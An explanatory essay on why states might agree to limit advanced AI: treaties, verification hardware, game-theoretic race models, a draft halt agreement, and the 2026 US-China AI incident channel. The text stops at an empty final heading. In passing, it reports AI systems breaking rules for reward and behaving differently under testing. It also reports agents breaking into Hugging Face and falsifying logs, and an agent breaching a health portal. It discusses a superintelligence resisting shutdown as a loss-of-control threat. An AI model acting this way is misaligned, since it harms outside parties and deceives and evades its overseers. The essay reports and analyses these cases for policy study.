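# Why states might make agreements on advanced AI and use technology to bind themselves to them

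## What AI agreements and technology-enabled commitments are

An advanced AI agreement is an agreement between states, legally binding or not, about developing, using or sharing the most capable AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper that uses the term only for treaties, gives examples of what states could agree to, such as a limit on how fast AI systems may carry out AI research by themselves, a ban on AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, or a promise by the leading countries to share the future benefits of AI with others.

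A technology-enabled commitment is a promise that a state backs with hardware or software as well as a signature. The technology either lets other states check that the state is keeping its promise or makes the promise hard to break.

States have a use for such devices because no world sovereign enforces their agreements. Oye (1985) starts from this fact in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, but notes that states often manage to act on shared interests anyway, through negotiation, international institutions or tacit restraint. Whether governments will do so for AI depends on what each expects to gain and how far each can trust the others.

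### Treaties, declarations and confidence-building measures

A treaty creates duties under international law once enough countries have ratified it, or formally accepted it after signing. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, calls its convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By October 2026 twenty countries and the European Union had signed it. The signatories include the United States but not China. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed only the EU's, so the convention was not yet in force.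 It covers AI in general, so it is only marginally an agreement on advanced AI.

In a political declaration, governments announce what they intend to do without accepting a legal duty to do it. The United States and the Soviet Union issued one in June 1990 on their future nuclear talks. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work), the declaration aimed to remove the incentive for a first nuclear strike by favouring weapons that could survive one.

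A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on one such measure, a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

### Compliance, verification and enforcement

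Suppose several states agree that nobody may release a powerful AI model widely until tests show that it does not help people build weapons of mass destruction. A state complies if the developers on its territory run the tests and hold back the models that fail. Verification is how the other states find out whether it complies. Enforcement is whatever stops a state from breaking the rule, or what happens if it does.

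Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether others are complying, and they think whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that when a government refuses to cooperate with a check, others can presume a violation without catching the forbidden act itself, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. They also warn that a model could still be dangerous even if a state proves that it kept to a limit on the number of computing operations used in training.

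Proposals for enforcing AI agreements range from almost no enforcement to military force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, argued in Time magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *The Manhattan Trap* cites his article as an example of a demand that a treaty could probably do without, because once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be for all of them, the prospect of a race may be enough to deter them from breaking the treaty. Which view is right depends heavily on what the states want.

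### How technology can back a promise

Road traffic is a rough comparison. A speed camera records how fast drivers go, a limiter keeps the car below a set speed, and a chauffeur can refuse an order to drive too fast.

Some technologies reveal a state's conduct, as a camera would. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would read the data passing between AI chips, meters that would record a data centre's power use, and chips that would log their own activity. A state monitored in this way can still break its promise, but the other states find out sooner.

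Technology can prevent a state from breaching an agreement, or at least make a breach slow and expensive. For instance, a chip might stop running unless it holds a current authorisation. Whoever grants that authorisation then has power over another country's computers. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any mechanism for checking compliance that can also enforce it, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

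An AI agent, meaning a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and then pursues the goal by itself, could help a state keep its commitments. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their operators except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Unlike a speed limiter, which applies one fixed threshold, such an agent would have to interpret the treaty and decide whether it covers the case at hand, so the commitment is only as reliable as the agent's legal judgement.

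None of this binds a state absolutely. A government that physically controls a data centre can eventually replace the chips, and it can switch to a different agent. The other parties gain warning and delay. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the monitoring tools have yet to be built or seriously tested.

### Motives and stated reasons

A state's motive for an agreement is the benefit it expects, which may differ from the reason its government gives in public. The United States and China described their September 2026 talks in several ways. A White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times described a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Donald Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress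 because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Trump's remark is a guess about China's motive, and none of these statements shows why either government agreed to the dialogue.

"What a state wants" is shorthand, since presidents, armed forces, legislatures and companies can want different things from the same agreement. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes restraint harder, while urgent needs at home make weapons look more expensive. He adds that leaders cannot bind their successors. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under Joe Biden but has not ratified it under Donald Trump.

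Outsiders therefore have to infer governments' motives from what they say, what they give up, the terms they demand and what they do later. Statements are easy to find but also easy to fake, although a memo that officials write for one another deserves more weight than a speech. Sacrifices are better evidence. A government that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors gives up some secrecy, which it is unlikely to do just for publicity.

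The terms of a proposal can reveal even more. During the Eisenhower years, both Washington and Moscow proposed plans for general and complete disarmament. Michael Krepon writes in *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that each side deliberately ordered the steps in a way the other would find objectionable, which suggests that the governments cared more about the credit than about disarming. Later conduct is the slowest test, and it is also ambiguous. A state may leave a signed agreement unratified for years because its interest has faded, or merely because its parliament is slow.

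### Cooperation between potential enemies

The idea that rivals could have honest motives for an agreement owes much to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They argued that the military relationship between potential enemies is never purely one of conflict. According to Krepon in Arms Control Wonk, they saw three aims that such states could share: avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

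On this view, a state pursues arms control for its own security. Schelling and Halperin thought its aims should be substantially the same as those of military strategy. They thought it could mean more weapons of some types rather than fewer, and that states could pursue it through unilateral steps or unspoken understandings as well as treaties. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper from the same period, likewise says that by some measures the level of armament might not fall at all.

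Two governments can sign an agreement on AI while distrusting each other and competing hard, as long as there is some outcome they both want to avoid. Signing is therefore poor evidence of goodwill.

### Three basic games

States' interests can conflict and overlap to different degrees. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has names for the main cases. In the tables below, State A chooses the row and State B the column. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

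In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 10. A promise alone doesn't help, since each side does best by breaking it. Cooperation is more likely if the two expect to face the same choice repeatedly, because a state that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. Jervis also points out that each player would give up its own power to defect if the other lost that power too, which is the basic case for technology that blocks a breach.

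In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it expects the other to race. The classic version is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together eat well, but one who runs off after a rabbit leaves the rest with nothing. *The Manhattan Trap* applies it to superintelligence with these payoffs:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
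| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change from the prisoner's dilemma above is that the reward for racing alone falls from 12 to 2. This creates two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both race. Which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back earns A 10*p* on average, and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better for A when *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. *The Manhattan Trap* uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

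That argument depends heavily on the table's payoff of zero for holding back alone. Jervis thinks the fear of exploitation drives states apart most strongly, and a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would set that payoff far below zero. At −20, A needs to be about 72% sure that B will hold back before doing the same. But if a mutual race would also be worth −20 to each state, A never does worse by holding back, however unsure it is of B. Much of the dispute about AI races is therefore about how governments compare the harm of losing a race with the harm of a mutual race.

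Governments do not always consider every possible outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. The memo's author, W. G. Nicholson, favoured building and never mentioned the possibility of neither side building. Because the memo omits this fourth outcome, it is impossible to tell from it whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

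In a pure coordination problem, the parties need to make matching choices but do not mind which ones. Two governments that set up an incident channel, for example, need a common format for their reports.

| Pure coordination | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Once both sides have settled on a format, neither gains by departing from it, so the agreement needs little checking and no penalties. Often their interests conflict a little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than alone. Either shop is a stable choice, and the friends disagree only about which one to pick.

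### The states and companies that matter most

A game between two players, the United States and China, is a defensible simplification for AI. Roussel and colleagues justify it by the immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence would require. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An agreement that left out either country would therefore leave a leading developer free to race.

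The makers of advanced chips matter because large-scale AI work takes thousands of these chips running for months, and very few companies can produce them. Nvidia in the United States designs many of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs. The governments that host these companies can withhold chips from other countries or require safeguards in the chips the companies sell. US export controls on high-end AI chips already cover more than a dozen countries, Baker and colleagues report.

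## Avoiding a disaster that would hit every side

A state could hold back from building superintelligence for purely selfish reasons, if it expects the attempt to end in disaster for itself. The disaster in question is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system that is causing serious harm. The argument goes like this:

- Loss of control would harm the state that built the system and its rivals alike.
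- A race makes loss of control more likely.
- The expected harm can outweigh the expected prize.
- Each state can therefore be better off holding back, at least if its rivals do the same.

Every premise is open to challenge, and the "at least" in the conclusion leaves states needing some assurance about each other.

### Harm to the developer and its rival

Unlike most weapons, an AI system outside anyone's control could harm its developer as easily as anyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that such a system could do this without being hostile. It might use up resources that people need, and it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since a shutdown would keep it from achieving almost any goal. Copies of it could spread through the internet, so one country could hardly contain the harm.

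The premise is strongest for the worst disasters. If an AI system crippled only the power grid of the country that developed it, the rival might benefit. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) acknowledge that one country may be better than another at pushing the risks onto others. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

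Researchers also disagree about how likely a superintelligence is to escape control. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw a chance of at least 50% that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Newer evidence comes from existing systems, some of which have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of a reward. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR described one example, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. Some systems can also tell when people are testing them and change their behaviour. This evidence falls far short of showing that a superintelligence would overpower governments, but a state does not need to be certain of that disaster to want to avoid it.

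### How a race affects safety

Precautions take time, and a developer in a hurry can skip them. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would leave less time to learn how to control superintelligence and would draw money and researchers away from that work. They also expect it to increase secrecy and reduce cooperation on safety between American and Chinese scientists.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Since precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*,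 measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level *s* is *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, meaning that no team gains by changing its own level alone. For two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

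Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if the two bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. So inspections that reveal how far each side has got, as well as whether it is complying, could make a race more dangerous if the agreement later breaks down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the danger. He argued in 2024 that the United States should race hard to build up a lead, then "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would spend its lead on safety, both of which are large assumptions. But they also warn supporters of restraint that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available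 hardware in the long run. A pause therefore gives researchers time, and lowers the risk only if they use it well.

### The harm against the prize

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offers a test for the third premise. It assigns a value of zero to a world where neither side builds superintelligence. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, building superintelligence alone has a negative expected value once the risk of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 10% if *k* is 9 and 1% if *k* is 99.

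This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. A state that trusts its rival to hold back is comparing a world where nobody builds superintelligence with one where it builds alone, and it doesn't lose the race in either. Fear of losing affects its choice only when it is unsure whether its rival will hold back.

*k* could be smaller than it first seems. A reader of the post objected that the prize might be enormous too, since superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that few government decision-makers are thinking about life extension. That is probably true today, but leaders who come to believe in the danger of superintelligence may come to believe in its benefits at the same time.

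### A simplified example

This illustrative example is simpler than the published models. Two equally capable states can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 1, but with a 15% risk of disaster. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is 27.75%, because each project independently has a 15% chance of going wrong (1 − 0.85² = 0.2775). Losing without a disaster is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −*C* to each state.

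| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15*C*, 0.85 − 0.15*C* |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C*, −0.15*C* | 0.36 − 0.2775*C*, 0.36 − 0.2775*C* |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too when 0.5 exceeds 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which happens when *C* is above about 2.33. If B races, A does better by pausing when −0.15*C* exceeds 0.36 − 0.2775*C*, which happens when *C* is above about 2.83. So there are three ranges:

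- Below 2.33, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 2.33 and 2.83, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above 2.83, each state pauses whatever the other does.

*C* measures how far a disaster falls below losing the race, which is why a threshold of 2.33 may look low. Measured from a mutual pause instead, a disaster at that threshold is 5.67 times as bad as winning is good. The formula in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same figure for a 15% risk.

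The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If each project had a 5% chance of going wrong, the thresholds would be 9 and 9.5. The top range exists only because two racing states are more dangerous than one. If the risk stayed at 15% however many states raced, pausing would not make a state with a racing rival any safer, so it would gain nothing by pausing, however terrible the disaster.

### What moves states between racing and pausing

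Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model, published in May 2026, with four variables:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (it makes no difference who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is the harm a disaster does to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
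- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how loosely capability and speed decide who wins.

As in the simplified example, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. Only the winner's precautions matter, so two racing states face a total risk of 15%, rather than the 27.75% that two independent risks would produce. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no disaster. With *σ* at 0.1, a state that races has about an 82% chance of beating an equally capable rival that pauses, and the rival has about an 18% chance of winning. "Pausing" in this model therefore means developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. This assumption favors the case for a pause, since nobody knows how to develop superintelligence with perfect safety.

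The appendix derives the thresholds. Let *L* be the rival's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, and let *B* be 0.15/*σ*, the boost that a state gets from racing. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

The two thresholds for each state produce four possible outcomes: both states race, both pause, they face a trust dilemma, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. Putting numbers into the formulas shows when each outcome occurs.

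| Situation | Both race | Trust dilemma | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| Equal states, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | never | above 5.91 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | never | above 2.16 |
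| One state ahead (*Δ* = 0.2, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, because a state loses less by coming second. More uncertainty also helps, because racing then raises a state's chance of winning by less. With *σ* at 0.2, a state that races while an equal rival pauses has a 68% chance of winning instead of 82%. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state or the other always wins in their formulas, so the model does not really cover the case where nobody succeeds.

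When one state leads, the main obstacle to a pause is the laggard's incentive to continue rather than a lack of trust. In the last row, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. It will pause at a fairly low *C*, but the laggard could use that pause to get ahead, so it stops only at a much higher *C*. Once *C* passes 3.56, both states pause without having to trust each other, whereas equally matched states would need a *C* of 8.86.

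The 15% is the weakest number in the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Those answers are about how advanced AI will turn out overall, not the danger that racing adds. The model is more useful for showing what pushes states towards restraint than how close they are to it.

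Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing line with different assumptions. In their model, a country that accelerates alone is more likely to come first, but its acceleration harms both countries. If accelerating alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the harm to each is less than 30% of the difference in value between coming first and second, and in a trust dilemma when the harm is greater.

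They also let the countries choose repeatedly until one reaches AGI. Restraint is then easier to sustain while AGI seems far off, provided that steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, those benefits count for less, and so does the threat of retaliation in later rounds. This suggests that governments would find it easier to agree early, when they are also least likely to be alarmed. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

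### The case that racing defeats itself

People who favour a race to superintelligence assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that they make racing irrational.

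A decisive advantage would have to include a way to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, so the rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. It might not attack if it failed to see what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. But the case for racing assumes that rivals do see what is at stake, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety. The leader would also lose its lead if the rival could steal its research, but preventing the theft would make an attack more tempting.

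The same assumptions make loss of control more frightening. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a jump would give developers little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. Even if they did, the few people in charge of the system would hold enormous power at home, and an American project could end up destroying the liberal democracy its supporters want to defend.

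A numerical example in the same paper shows why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about survival will choose the 10% risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision, even if it left some room for cheating.

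This argument works only against people who expect AI to bring a sudden and decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces gradually can try to stay ahead without accepting either assumption, and *The Manhattan Trap* does not treat such competition as a race to superintelligence.

People disagree about whether the advantage would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, while others think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. If either view is right, there is less reason to race. But a system too weak to overcome a great power's defences might also do less damage if it got out of control, so *W* and *C* could fall together. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out this kind of link between rewards and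 costs.

### Leaders who see less danger, or fear defeat more

Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on the risk they perceive, and argue that the perceived danger of losing control of AI is rising. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, expressing concern about catastrophic risks from AI. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

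None of this shows that any government's *C* is above the threshold. Founding an institute is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in AI, so it is weak evidence of how much a government would give up. Rendall and colleagues also judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

The two states' perceptions of the danger must also match. Suppose, in the simplified example, that A puts *C* at 5 and B puts it at 1. A will pause and B will race, so A will face the danger anyway and also lose the race. If A instead puts *C* at 2.5, both will race, although A would have preferred a mutual pause. A state worried about loss of control therefore has a reason to share its evidence with its rival, even if it shares nothing else.

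A government may also believe the danger is real and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the simplified example, a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a *C* of zero. If the rival paused, such a leader would pause too only if racing alone carried a risk of disaster above 50%, and if the rival raced, the leader would race at any risk short of certainty.

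A frontrunner might be able to make defeat less frightening to its rival by promising it a share of the benefits or guaranteeing its security, if the rival believed such promises. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, when the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard in the last row of the table stops racing at a cost of 2.19 instead of 3.56.

### Washington and Beijing reject a slowdown

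Both governments had a chance to endorse restraint in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run xAI and OpenAI, agreed. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

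Donald Trump rejected the idea the same day. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that America must beat China, and called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". Attitudes in China had not obviously softened by December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, telling a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". He was not announcing government policy.

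This is strong evidence against a pause any time soon. It is weaker evidence about whether a mutual pause would serve either country's interests, because a state in a trust dilemma that distrusts its rival will refuse to slow down just as firmly as a state in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides were plainly suspicious. Trump said the critics were playing into the hands of people who want to stop AI, who "could also be China". The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back.

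The newspaper had some grounds for this. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. Beijing was therefore not rejecting an offer of equal restraint, and it did not deny the danger altogether. Mint reports that China's internet regulator has updated its AI safety framework, which stresses the need to monitor whether AI could outgrow human control. The Global Times itself warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control.

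It is also unclear how hard either country is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to get there first, and they note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If they are right, an agreement might only have to keep the two countries from starting a race, which is easier than getting them to stop one. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

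### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has produced the fullest set of terms based on this motive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the draft in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

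The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

The central rule limits the total number of computing operations that a developer may use to train a model.

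| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

This limit would prevent developers from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models. To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and require any group of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to operate in a monitored facility.

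The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. Limits on chips would slowly become useless unless work on algorithms stopped too. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues consider this manageable because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

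If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its AI projects. These terms are much harsher than those in *The Manhattan Trap*, which relies mainly on a shared fear of the race. Governments that all believed in the danger might need little policing, but the terms Scher and colleagues propose are also meant to restrain a government that does not believe in it, or that believes in it and takes the risk anyway.

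They acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Central control of computing and surveillance of researchers could help authoritarian governments, although the authors think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be worse. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke away might build superintelligence before others could stop it.

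Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to any of this, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The restrictions could end once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and governments had set up a jointly monitored project to develop it. The agreement may not last that long. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere would have to choose between accepting that risk and leaving the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

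## Preventing accidental war and misread incidents

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing both rejected a slowdown but agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. These positions are compatible because a state that wants to win a technological race can still want to avoid a war that neither side chose, and can take steps to avoid one without giving up any capability.

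Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, but Trump did not agree to slow development. After the September summit he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an American national security publication, therefore treats the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. The channel would not slow innovation in either country or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of international trade, suggests that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological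 lead.

This motive applies only to wars that start by mistake. A hotline will not stop a state that understands the situation and attacks on purpose, for instance because it fears what a rival's AI will be able to do in a few years.

### How AI could start a war that nobody chose

An accidental war could start with a false warning. Armed forces can use AI to sift intelligence and watch for signs of attack, but according to War on the Rocks, such a system could distort or invent evidence of a coming nuclear strike. Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision does not remove this danger, because that person would be relying on the system's reports.

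Advice from AI could also raise the risk of accidental war. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. A commander can reject such advice but may have little time to consider it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations.

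A government could also mistake an AI accident for an attack. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is a US ally, but if the portal had belonged to China's armed forces, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the US government. Any falsified logs would have made it harder for Washington to prove its innocence.

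The evidence for this third route is the strongest, since AI agents have already broken into outsiders' systems. The other two routes are more speculative. War on the Rocks mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, but a single sentence is weak evidence for such a serious claim. Liao says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios for how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war.

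### Why warnings need little checking

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an AI agent accidentally shutting down a hospital in another country as an incident worth reporting. Suppose country A's agent does this in country B. If A says nothing, there is a 5% chance that B mistakes the incident for an attack and retaliates. If A warns B promptly, the chance falls to 1%. If a war would do A 100 units of harm, the warning reduces A's expected harm by 4 units, and A should send it as long as the embarrassment and loss of secrecy would do less harm than that. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation does not depend on whether B would do the same for A.

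The parties need little verification because even incomplete reporting is useful. If state A reports only half of its accidents, state B still learns about that half, and it knows no less about the rest than it would without the reporting channel. A limit on training needs more verification, because one hidden breach could let the cheater win the race.

A will not always want to warn B about an accident. If B is unlikely to trace the accident to A, A risks little by staying silent, and a warning would only draw attention to it. A warning can also reveal how A's systems work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that how long a US-China channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Even if both governments value the channel, they will therefore probably leave some accidents unreported.

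### A state that uses the channel to lie

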